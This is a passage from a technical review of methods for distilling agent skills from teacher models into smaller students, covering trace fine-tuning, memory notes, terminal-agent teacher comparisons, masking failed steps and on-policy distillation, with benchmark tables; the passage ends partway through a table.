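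On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the student's overall score for report quality rose from 33.38 to 46.24 with fine-tuning and to 48.48 with reinforcement learning. OAgents-DR, a multi-agent system of the kind being copied, scored 50.76. Imitation through fine-tuning therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap, and reinforcement learning brought the total to 87%. The 87% may be inflated, because the reinforcement learning rewarded the same four qualities that the benchmark grades: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, as judged by a language model.

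On the same benchmark, the share of citations that supported the model's claims fell from 44% before training to 32% after, though the finished student supplied nearly three times as many useful citations. OAgents-DR's share was only 37%, so inaccurate citing may be part of what the student learned. On a second benchmark, however, the student had the highest citation precision of the systems compared.

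A single student also has a longer history to reread than each member of a team would. In the earlier example, one agent read 480,000 tokens over 20 steps. With the same prompt and step sizes, four agents working for five steps each would read 180,000 tokens in total, excluding the planner and the summariser. A merged student must therefore make its savings elsewhere, for example by avoiding duplicated work and messages between agents.

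It is also unclear how much a team knows that a single agent doesn't. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a short argument from information theory. Let *C* be everything a single agent can see, *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on, and *Y* the correct answer. The messages are computed from *C*, so they can't contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

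$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

An ideal single agent with the full context should therefore do at least as well as the team. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, so a team may still do better. In OPPO's own test, GPT-5 scored 42.92 alone and 49.60 with the parallel workflow, but the workflow also gave it more steps, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from teamwork.

Copying a team's procedure can also hurt performance. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, gave a single agent written guidance taken from a multi-agent workflow for estimating causal effects. Its score for choosing the right method rose by 19.6 points, but its score for the accuracy of its numerical estimates on the same problems fell by 10.3 points.

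### Notes instead of training

In *Agent Memory Distillation*, Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) give the student the teacher's notes to use while it works, without changing the student's parameters. The teacher, GPT-5 mini, first attempts a set of tasks. From each successful trace, it writes an overall plan for the task. It also splits the trace into subtasks, such as logging in or fetching every page of a list, and stores each with the code that worked. A third set of notes records how the teacher called each function.

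When the student receives a task, the harness retrieves the plan from the most similar stored task. The student splits its own task into at most six subtasks, and the harness finds one worked example for each. The harness adds the plan and the examples to the prompt before the student's first action. It uses the notes on functions only when a call fails, adding an example of a correct call to the error message.

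Averaged over four students with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the notes raised success by 27.2 points on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email and payments. The average gain was 11.2 points on BFCL V3, a test of function calls, and 3.4 points on ToolSandbox, where a simulated user talks to the agent. Most of the improvement came from the examples of subtasks. On AppWorld, Qwen3-4B scored 14.9% without notes, 22.0% with plans alone and 47.0% with both plans and subtask examples. Replacing the code in the examples with prose cut the final score from 49.4% to 23.2%.

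These headline results have a weakness. The teacher wrote its notes on the same tasks that the students then faced, so a student could retrieve a plan for the very task in front of it. Kim and colleagues checked this by barring Qwen3-4B from notes on its current task:

| Qwen3-4B | AppWorld | BFCL V3 | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 14.9% | 15.5% | 16.3% |
| Notes from all tasks | 49.4% | 38.5% | 20.2% |
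| Notes from other tasks only | 46.4% | 31.0% | 23.3% |
| Teacher | 50.0% | 36.5% | 28.7% |

Most of the benefit on AppWorld remains, but about a third of the gain on BFCL V3 disappears. The improvement on ToolSandbox amounts to about four tasks out of 129. In a stricter check, Kim and colleagues built the notes from 70% of the tasks and tested on the rest, and the AppWorld score rose from 16.1% to 41.1%. That is a large gain for a model that wasn't retrained, but it is within one benchmark, where different tasks use the same apps and functions. They did not test open-ended coding or tasks that require looking at a screen, and their notes stay fixed even when the student discovers something new.

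The student must also be able to use the notes. Qwen3-1.7B reached only 21.4% on AppWorld with them, and Llama 3.1 8B only 27.4%. Qwen3-4B dropped from 49.4% to 33.3% when given five examples per subtask instead of one. For models too weak to use the notes well, training on traces may still be the better choice, since it teaches the basic skill of writing valid actions. Kang and colleagues' 1.5B model, for example, could barely use tools before training.

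Notes add tokens that the student rereads at every step, but they can still make a run cheaper by shortening it. On AppWorld they cut Qwen3-4B's average run from 23.8 turns to 14.9. With the same invented prompt and step sizes as before, the student reads 672,000 tokens in a 24-step run and about half as many, 330,000, in a 15-step run with 3,000 tokens of notes. Storage is negligible. *DuoMem* (2026), a related method, keeps the teacher's memories for a whole set of tasks in a few megabytes of text. The operator still pays for the teacher's runs but not for training, and can start quickly. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, the teacher handles a small share of a batch of tasks, and a cheaper student does the rest straight away, with the teacher's examples retrieved at each step.

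## Terminal agents: why the strongest teacher produced the weakest students

The search-and-code students all learned from a single teacher, so those experiments don't show whether a stronger teacher would have produced better students. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared four teachers for terminal agents, which do all their work by typing commands into a Linux command line. Contrary to what many developers assume, the teacher that solved the most tasks itself produced the weakest students.

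### Four teachers on the same 8,100 tasks

Yang and colleagues collected questions with accepted answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post technical problems. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each question into a task with an instruction, input files, a reference solution and a set of tests. A program then built each task in an isolated container, ran the reference solution and applied the tests. Of 36,846 candidates, 15,389 passed and became the Terminal-Lego collection. Most of the others timed out, failed to build, or had tests that the reference solution failed.

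All four teachers worked in the same harness, Terminus-2, which gives a model nothing but a terminal. At each turn the model writes a short analysis, a plan and some commands, and the harness returns the terminal's output. Yang and colleagues compared the teachers on tasks that all four had solved, taking about 8,100 successful traces from each. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each set separately and ran the students three times on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks:

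| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per trace | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Every teacher helped, since the untrained models score only 2.5% and 3.4%. But DeepSeek's larger student solved about 18 of the 89 tasks on average and Claude's about 14, although Claude itself solves far more than DeepSeek. (Claude's official score in Terminus-2 is lower, at 62.9%, but still the highest of the four.)

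With so few tasks, some of these differences could be luck. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), an open project on training data for agents, also ran 32B students three times on this benchmark, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. At that level of noise, two students' scores need to differ by about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Claude's and DeepSeek's students differ by about five points at both sizes, but GLM-5's and DeepSeek's larger students differ by only 1.1. The table also doesn't show that teaching gets steadily worse as teachers get stronger, since GLM-5 is a better agent than Qwen3.5-Plus and its students did at least as well.

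### What the short traces leave out

Claude finished in about half as many turns as DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek more often lists directories, reads files and runs partial commands before it changes anything, while Claude more often makes the change straight away. This works for a strong model because it usually guesses correctly what a file contains. A student trained on its traces learns to skip the checks too, but its guesses are much worse.

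Yang and colleagues measure this habit with the Targeted Observation Ratio (TOR), the share of a trace's actions that follow a look at the relevant file or directory:

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{|\{a \in A : \exists\, o \in O,\; o \prec a \wedge \text{align}(o,a)\}|}{|A|}$$

*A* is the set of action commands, which change or run something, and *O* is the set of observation commands, which only inspect. An action *a* counts if some observation *o* came before it (*o* ≺ *a*) and concerned the same path or a closely related one, such as the folder that contains the file. Take an invented trace in which an agent repairs a script that converts a data file:

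| Order | Command | Type | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Install a package | Action | No |
| 2 | Read src/convert.py | Observation | |
| 3 | Edit src/convert.py | Action | Yes, because of 2 |
| 4 | Run src/convert.py | Action | Yes, because of 2 |
| 5 | Read out/result.csv | Observation | |
| 6 | Write docs/notes.md | Action | No |
| 7 | Make tools/run.sh executable | Action | No |

Two of the five actions count, so the ratio is 40%. Reading the result at step 5 is good practice, but it doesn't raise the ratio because no later action touches that file. This is a serious gap in the measure because the ratio misses much of DeepSeek's checking. When DeepSeek looked and acted in the same turn, it looked only afterwards in 48% of cases and only beforehand in 30%.

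The ratios for the actual traces are much lower, at 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. The 32B students' scores follow the same order. The number of turns predicts the scores less well, since GLM-5 used fewer turns than Qwen3.5-Plus but had the better student. With only four teachers, though, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24.

### Testing the explanation

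Yang and colleagues therefore varied the training data while keeping DeepSeek as the teacher. For some tests, they had DeepSeek attempt about 1,100 hard tasks five times each so they could compare different successful traces of the same task.

| DeepSeek traces used for training | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks, shortest successful trace | 6.0% | 13.9% |
| Hard tasks, longest successful trace | 5.2% | 12.7% |
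| Hard tasks, trace with high TOR | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| Hard tasks, trace with low TOR | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| 8,100 successful traces | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| The same, with observation-only turns masked | 3.8% | 13.8% |
| 2,500 failed traces | 3.5% | 16.1% |

Length alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's advantage. The longest traces averaged 12.2 turns and the shortest 8.9, and the students trained on the longest did slightly worse. Raoof and colleagues, however, got better students by dropping traces with fewer than five turns. With the same number of training tokens, their 8B student scored 10.9% on Terminal-Bench with the filter and 7.1% with a random selection. But the filter also changes which tasks remain, and tasks that take more turns are probably harder. Extra turns seem to help when the task requires them, but not when the teacher simply takes a longer route.

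DeepSeek also makes more mistakes, so its students might have benefited from training on examples of it recovering. To check, Yang and colleagues kept only the 1,700 or so tasks on which no teacher's terminal output contained an error message, which left about a fifth of the data. DeepSeek's larger student still scored 19.1%, compared with 15.4% for GLM-5's, 11.2% for Qwen3.5-Plus's and 10.5% for Claude's. The gap between DeepSeek's and Claude's students grew from five points to almost nine.

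The masking test gives more direct evidence for the role of observation. The student could still read the observation turns in the history, but it was no longer trained to write those commands. The 32B student's score fell by almost seven points. Evidently the student has to learn to make its own checks as well as read the results of someone else's. But the masking also removed about 40% of its training turns, which could lower the score by itself.

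In a follow-up test, Yang and colleagues masked the same number of turns in each version. The 32B student scored 17.2% when the masked turns contained targeted observations, 19.1% when they were chosen at random, and 19.7% when they contained only untargeted observations. This order fits the explanation, but the gaps could be due to chance, as could the 2.8-point gap between the high-TOR and low-TOR traces.

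In the most convincing test, Yang and colleagues changed the behaviour of a single teacher. They told Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly before writing or modifying anything, and collected new traces on the same tasks. Claude's ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%, level with GLM-5's student. Claude's own success rate on the full set of tasks also rose, from 88.7% to 95.4%, so it had been skipping checks that would have helped it too. A developer could therefore correct much of the problem by adding two lines to the prompt, without switching to a weaker teacher.

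### Would it hold for harder tasks and better students?

A strong teacher's main advantage is that it can solve tasks that weaker teachers can't. Yang and colleagues removed this advantage by using only tasks that all four teachers had solved, a little over half of the collection. This allowed a fair comparison of teaching styles, but a developer choosing a teacher would also want the traces that only Claude could provide.

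The tasks are fairly easy. DeepSeek solved about 84% of them, not far behind Claude. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran one teacher on samples from several collections. Terminal-Lego tasks took an average of 4.5 turns, compared with 52.8 for the paper's own tasks. An expert model has the least reason to check its work on easy tasks. Claude also wrote these tasks, including the input files, so it may have been unusually good at guessing what the files contained. It might have had to inspect the files more often on longer tasks written by another model.

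Raoof and colleagues provide evidence from a different set of tasks, and they did not limit the comparison to tasks that every teacher had solved. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 traces from each of five teachers:

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 28.0% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| GLM 5 | 33.0% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
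| GLM 4.6 | 26.0% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix reported bugs in real software, and TBLite is a set of 100 tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, was the strongest of the five on these benchmarks and the worst teacher on all three. None of the other four is clearly the best teacher. Raoof and colleagues rank GLM 4.7 first after giving each benchmark equal weight, but Kimi K2.5 has the higher plain average.

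Studies of reasoning without tools have found a similar pattern. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 235 and 671 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. But smaller teachers are not always better, since a 4-billion-parameter teacher could also be a poor choice for a 14-billion-parameter student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing a teacher to suit the student's current abilities.

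Another explanation that fits both agent studies is that the worst teacher in each was a closed model whose developer hides its raw reasoning, which also makes the model harder to copy. If Claude worked out in hidden reasoning what a file probably contained, the student would be trained only on the resulting command and whatever Claude wrote in its analysis and plan. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that data without the reasoning tokens is very hard to train on. Even traces that include reasoning may have gaps. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes terminal traces from Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking and the open-weight GLM-5.2 in which only some turns include the model's own reasoning text.

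Hidden reasoning probably accounts for part of the difference, but it can't easily explain why Claude became a better teacher when told to inspect first. That instruction changed Claude's visible behaviour without making its raw reasoning any more available. Separating the two causes would require training students on the same open-weight teacher's traces with and without the reasoning.

Both agent studies also used only Qwen3 students, which can barely operate a terminal before training. Newer small models are far better. *Tmax* (2026) reports 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for a 9-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-27B, which scores 41.6% before further training, well above the 24.3% that Yang and colleagues reached with their best student. Fine-tuning on just 2,852 long traces from DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised Qwen3.5-27B's score to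 55.8%.

A student that already checks its environment before acting may learn less from a careful teacher than from one that can solve hard problems. Zou and colleagues compared two teachers on 100 of their tasks and chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 50%, compared with 44% for GLM-5.2, and acted on the terminal's feedback over longer stretches. They did not train students on both, so the comparison of teachers by their students' performance has yet to be repeated with a student this capable.

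### Keeping the good steps of failed runs

The failed DeepSeek traces were surprisingly useful for the 32B student, which scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 of them, about the same as with 8,100 successful traces from Claude. The 8B student, trained on the same failed traces, scored only 3.5%, one point above the untrained model, apparently because it couldn't separate the useful steps from the mistakes.

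In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) got better results with an 8B student and far more data. The student scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on all the traces from their synthetic tasks, and 5.1% after training on only the successful ones. They suggest that failed traces expose the student to realistic errors and recoveries. But the full set contained 264,000 traces and the successful part 83,000, which may explain much of the gain.

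Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, separated the two more carefully in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026). The usual practice, rejection sampling fine-tuning, discards every run that fails its final tests, which would be 61% of the about 25,000 runs in the collection they used. But when they examined 20 traces by hand, at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones were mistakes.

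In their method, another language model, the critic, reads each failed run and labels every step as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training then masks the harmful steps, keeping them in the history but giving them a weight of zero, as with the bad division in the Neptune run.

Slinko and colleagues took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs, used Claude 4 Sonnet as the critic and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They evaluated each version on SWE-bench Verified at least seven times:

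| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| Both, with no masking | 28.5% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in the failed runs | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4% |

Training on failed runs alone improved the student about 90% as much as training on successful runs. Adding failed runs to the successful ones without masking lowered the score by 2.4 points, while adding them with masking raised it by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The masked runs made the student more reliable, but did not increase the share of issues it solved at least once in seven attempts, which was 45.8% with or without them.

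The gain is even more surprising because the critic was inaccurate. On 444 human-labelled steps, it flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. This could also explain why masking the successful runs made results worse. Successful runs contain fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the steps the critic flags in them are probably false alarms.

Applying the critic to the 5,000 failed runs cost $660, or about 13 cents per run, which is cheap compared with generating new traces on hard tasks. But the collection also held nearly 10,000 successful runs, and Slinko and colleagues did not test whether adding another 5,000 of them would have helped more. The method therefore makes most sense when successful runs are scarce.

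*SWE-Lego* (2026) uses a simpler version that needs no critic. It searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the step that caused each one, except when the agent was running tests or deliberately reproducing a bug. This raised the score by more than two points. However, it can't detect a wrong edit that produces no error message, which a critic might detect.

### Choosing tasks and traces

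These experiments suggest that students learn better from traces in which the teacher visibly checks its surroundings, and a developer can get more of these checks by asking the teacher for them. The other conditions concern the tasks and how well they suit the student.

The first is a reliable way to tell whether a run succeeded. Terminal-Lego includes only tasks whose reference solution passes the tests, so a failed run usually means the agent made a mistake. Pi and colleagues generated tests without reference solutions, so some of the runs they marked as failed may have been correct. Qwen3-32B scored 24.3% when Yang and colleagues trained it on 15,000 traces from their own tasks, and 17.2% to 19.9% when trained on each of three samples of the same size from Pi and colleagues' collection. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the teacher in both cases. The tasks also differed in subject and origin, so verification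 is only one possible reason for the gap.

Even a task with perfect tests teaches little if its files already contain most of the answer. Zou and colleagues describe a task that asked the agent to implement a function the environment already supplied, so the agent only had to change one constant. To catch such cases, they give the task to an agent that did not help write it. A reviewing model compares the attempt with the work the task was meant to require, and another agent rebuilds the task if the environment already contains part of that work.

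The steps also have to be within the student's reach. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained Qwen3-8B on only the opening part of each DeepSeek-V3.2 trace and varied how much they kept. They then gave the students eight attempts at each task in the first version of Terminal-Bench:

| Tokens kept per trace | Training time | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts |
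|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 hours | 24 | 78 |
| 8,000 | 22 hours | 25 | 97 |
| 12,000 | 35 hours | 29 | 111 |
| 16,000 | 51 hours | 26 | 110 |

Students trained on the shortest openings tended to stop too early, and those trained on the longest tended to keep going without much benefit. Late steps are also harder to learn from, because they follow long, varied histories that the student may never reach after its own early mistakes. Dang and colleagues therefore trained first on short openings, and then only on the half of the longer continuations that the student was already most likely to produce. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 122, and training took 23% less time than with all the data.

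This seems to conflict with the results for DeepSeek, the teacher from which Qwen3-32B learned the most. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's traces were the hardest for the student to predict. At the end of training, the loss was 0.18 per token on DeepSeek's traces and 0.06 to 0.07 on the other teachers' traces. This means the student assigned a probability of about 83% to a typical DeepSeek token and about 93% to a typical token from the other teachers.

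Both results can be right. Dang and colleagues chose among traces from one teacher, where an improbable continuation may be one the student can't follow. In a comparison across teachers, a high loss may instead reflect a useful habit that the student lacks, such as reading a file before editing it. Dang and colleagues also cite work on mathematics in which improbable examples became more useful for larger students that trained for longer, so a developer can't judge traces by their probability alone.

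In Raoof and colleagues' experiments, the choice of tasks mattered even more than the choice of teacher. Across 95 sources of tasks, the 8B students' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from 0.4% to 10.9%. Synthetic bugs in real software produced the best bug-fixer, while questions from ordinary computer users produced the best terminal agent. Mixing the four best sources raised the Terminal-Bench score to 8.2%, from 4.5% with the top-ranked source alone, and lowered the bug-fixing score by only about one point.

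Variety also determined how much the student gained from more data. When Raoof and colleagues generated more runs of the same tasks, scores levelled off between about 32,000 and 100,000 traces. They got further by rewriting 997 questions about Tezos, a cryptocurrency system, into more than 21,000 versions, even though this added no new underlying problems. The 32B student then reached 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five points higher than with 32,000 traces. Adding weaker sources, by going from the top eight to the top sixteen, lowered scores on all three benchmarks.

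## Teachers that correct the student's own attempts

A teacher's traces can't show the student how to recover from mistakes the teacher never made, however carefully a developer selects them. A student working in a terminal that edits the wrong file may have seen no example of what to do next.

A student will probably make at least one mistake in a long task. If it gets each step right with probability 0.98, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and its chance of completing 200 is below 2%. A mistake doesn't have to ruin the run, as the bad division in the Neptune example shows, but the student needs to know how to recover.

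### How errors grow with the length of a task

Researchers in robotics met this problem long before language models did office work. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed a learner that copies an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert reaches. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

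$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because a mistake at any of the *T* steps can spoil all the steps after it. This is a worst case, though some tasks reach it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a better bound for a learner whose error rate is *ε* in the situations it reaches itself:

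$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows about linearly with *T*. But if the learner deletes the only copy of a file, the expert can't recover it. In tasks where mistakes can be irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the second bound is no better than the first.

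If a learner errs on 2% of steps and its first mistake spoils everything that follows, it loses an average of about 19 steps in a 50-step task and 57 in a 100-step task. If each mistake spoils only the step on which it occurs, the learner loses an average of one step in the shorter task and two in the longer one.

To get a low error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, Ross and colleagues let the learner attempt the task, then ask the expert what it would have done in each situation. They add these answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat. They call the method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

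Copying doesn't always get so much worse on longer tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses copying with the logarithmic loss, the kind used in supervised fine-tuning. It assumes that the student can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert is also deterministic, the gap between the student's performance and the expert's grows at most linearly with the length of the task, and if the task gives a single reward for success, the bound on that gap doesn't depend on length. Under these conditions, correcting the student's own attempts has no general advantage over training it on recordings of the expert.

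A small student often violates the first assumption because it can't represent everything a much larger teacher does. Language models also usually choose words with some randomness, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return for random experts when every step counts. The case for corrections is therefore strongest for a weak student on a long task with recoverable mistakes.

### The objective, token by token

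On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to language models, with probabilities in place of the expert's chosen action. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student attempts a task in its harness, making its own tool calls and reading their results.
2. The teacher reads the attempt without writing anything. At each token the student wrote, it computes the probabilities it would have given to the possible tokens.
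3. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The updated student makes new attempts.

The usual measure of the difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. At one position in the text it is

$$D = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary, *π<sub>θ</sub>(v)* is the student's probability for token *v*, and *π<sub>T</sub>(v)* is the teacher's. Training averages *D* over the tokens that the student wrote. The mask on tool results still applies, as *IQuest-Q1* (2026) specifies for its command-line agent.

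Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some point, one that begins an edit and one that begins reading the file. The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher 0.3 and 0.7. Then

$$D = 0.8\,\log\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2\,\log\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.785 - 0.251 = 0.534$$

If training moves the student to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.087. It reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

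A version that needs less computation looks only at the token the student wrote and scores it by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. In this example, an edit scores log(0.3/0.8), or −0.98, and training makes it less likely. Reading scores log(0.7/0.2), or +1.25, and becomes more likely. Every token gets its own score, while reinforcement learning often has one score for the whole attempt.

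The divergence is called "reverse" because it uses the student's probabilities as weights. Fine-tuning on traces penalises a student for giving low probability to what the teacher wrote, whereas the reverse divergence mainly penalises it for tending to do things the teacher rarely would. This works well for correcting bad habits, but an action the student almost never takes barely affects the divergence. Developers therefore usually fine-tune on recorded examples first.

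### Several specialists, one student

The most direct comparison with recorded traces comes from *MOPD* (multi-teacher on-policy distillation), by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Xiaomi and Peking University. They wanted one model that was good at mathematics, following detailed instructions and repairing software. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on a broad set of examples, then used reinforcement learning to turn copies of the result into three specialists, one for each field. Another copy of the fine-tuned model became the student. It attempted tasks from all three fields, and the specialist for each field scored its attempts.

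| Model | SWE-bench Verified | AIME 2026 | IFBench (instructions) | Share of specialists' gain, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before merging | 35.8% | 54.5% | 42.7% | 0% |
| Specialist in each field | 51.2% | 63.7% | 78.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on specialists' traces | 45.8% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields together | 48.8% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 88% |
| On-policy distillation | 50.4% | 65.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

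Training on recorded traces passed on all of the gain in instruction-following, where the model gives a single answer. In software repair, where a run can last 50 turns, it passed on 65% of the gain, compared with 95% for on-policy distillation. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but three fields are limited evidence. On-policy distillation leads joint reinforcement learning by only 1.6 points in software repair, and Ma and colleagues ran that test once, so the difference could be due to chance.

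During merging, the student matched the software specialist after about 30,000 attempts, while joint reinforcement learning used its full budget of 150,000 or more in each field. But training the software specialist had already taken about 150,000 attempts, so the whole procedure didn't save computation. Such training is expensive for agents. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), each batch for the agent specialist contains 1,024 attempts at executable tasks, with up to two hours for each attempt. The practical benefit of the procedure is that teams can train specialists in parallel, and a failed run in one field doesn't force the others to restart.

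Training on recorded traces may also work better than it did here. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on recorded outputs matched the multi-teacher method. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites evidence that filtered responses can recover most of the gain when the specialists have stayed close to the student.

On-policy distillation also depends on how close the teacher is to the student. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model from the same family. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell to 51.6%, lower than before it had any teacher. In a version that compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score dropped below 1%. From the start, the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities had been about five times as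 large as with the specialist, so the student was mostly penalized for what it wrote and got few usable hints about what to write instead. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. A 4-billion-parameter student recovered the skill of a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning, but struggled to recover the skills of tool-use and medical specialists that had gone through supervised fine-tuning.

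Several developers now merge their own specialists in this way. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models. MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) may describe the largest set of teachers, with twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. They don't fit on the accelerators together, so the system swaps in one at a time. Only one teacher scores each attempt, so adding specialists doesn't increase the amount of scoring.

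### Giving more weight to the steps that matter

Plain on-policy distillation gives every correction equal weight, although most actions in a long run make little difference. *ToolOPD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to put a clean cup in a microwave. The agent takes 24 steps, many of them spent re-examining objects it has already seen, but success depends on taking the cup, washing it and putting it back.

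In their method, the teacher reads the finished attempt together with its outcome and writes a one-line rule. For the cup, the rule was to verify and clean objects before placing them in appliances. The teacher then computes the probability of each of the student's action tokens twice, with and without the rule in its prompt. If the attempt succeeded, tokens that the rule makes more likely receive weight. If it failed, tokens that the rule makes less likely do. All others get zero. The weight of a token is

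$$c = \max\big(0,\; 2\sigma(\beta\, d\, \Delta) - 1\big)$$

where Δ is the change in the log-probability, *d* is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, *β* sets the sensitivity, and *σ* is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. With *β* at 5, a rule that doubles a token's probability gives it a weight of 0.94 in a successful run and zero in a failed one. The average over an action's tokens determines how strongly the teacher corrects that action. The student also receives an ordinary reinforcement-learning reward.

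The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. These are the success rates of the smallest student, with 0.6 billion, on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), questions answered by searching, and purchases in a simulated shop:

| Training | ALFWorld (up to 50 turns) | SearchQA (up to 4) | WebShop (up to 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 29.8% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
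| Reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 31.6% | 10.9% |
| ToolOPD | 56.9% | 32.4% | 58.6% |

The gains over reinforcement learning are very large on the two longer tasks and negligible on the short one. A smaller student, with 1.7 billion parameters, also gained 21 and 15 points on the longer tasks but only 2 on the short one. Training this student on corrections without a reward made it worse on two of the three tasks than it was before training.

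Most of the improvement seems to come from combining rewards with corrections rather than from the weighting. In a separate comparison on ALFWorld, reinforcement learning alone reached 14.8%, plain corrections of the action tokens raised this to 53.9%, and the full method reached 59.4%. The extra teacher work slows training to 643 seconds per million tokens, compared with 151 for reinforcement learning. But ToolOPD needed fewer tokens, and on a test of tool calls it reached the same score with slightly less computation, 18.2 GPU-hours against 19.5. Zhao and colleagues did not train a student on recorded traces, so their results don't show how much corrections add to training on traces.

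### Checking an action before it runs

Even an immediate correction comes too late if the tool has already run. A bad search query brings back irrelevant pages, and the student reasons from them for the rest of the attempt. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026), the teacher checks the student's text as the student writes it. The student proposes a short chunk, and the teacher accepts each token that is among its own most likely choices. At the first token that isn't, the teacher substitutes its top choice, discards the rest of the chunk, and lets the student continue from there. The harness runs a tool call only after the teacher has checked the whole turn.

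Park and colleagues used this as preparation for reinforcement learning. Their teachers had 32 billion parameters and their students about 2 billion. One pair answered questions with a search tool, and the other answered questions about images with a tool that enlarges part of the picture. The table gives average accuracy, followed by the share of questions that the student got right at least once in four attempts:

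| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Search questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% / 32.7% | 61.9% / 68.1% |
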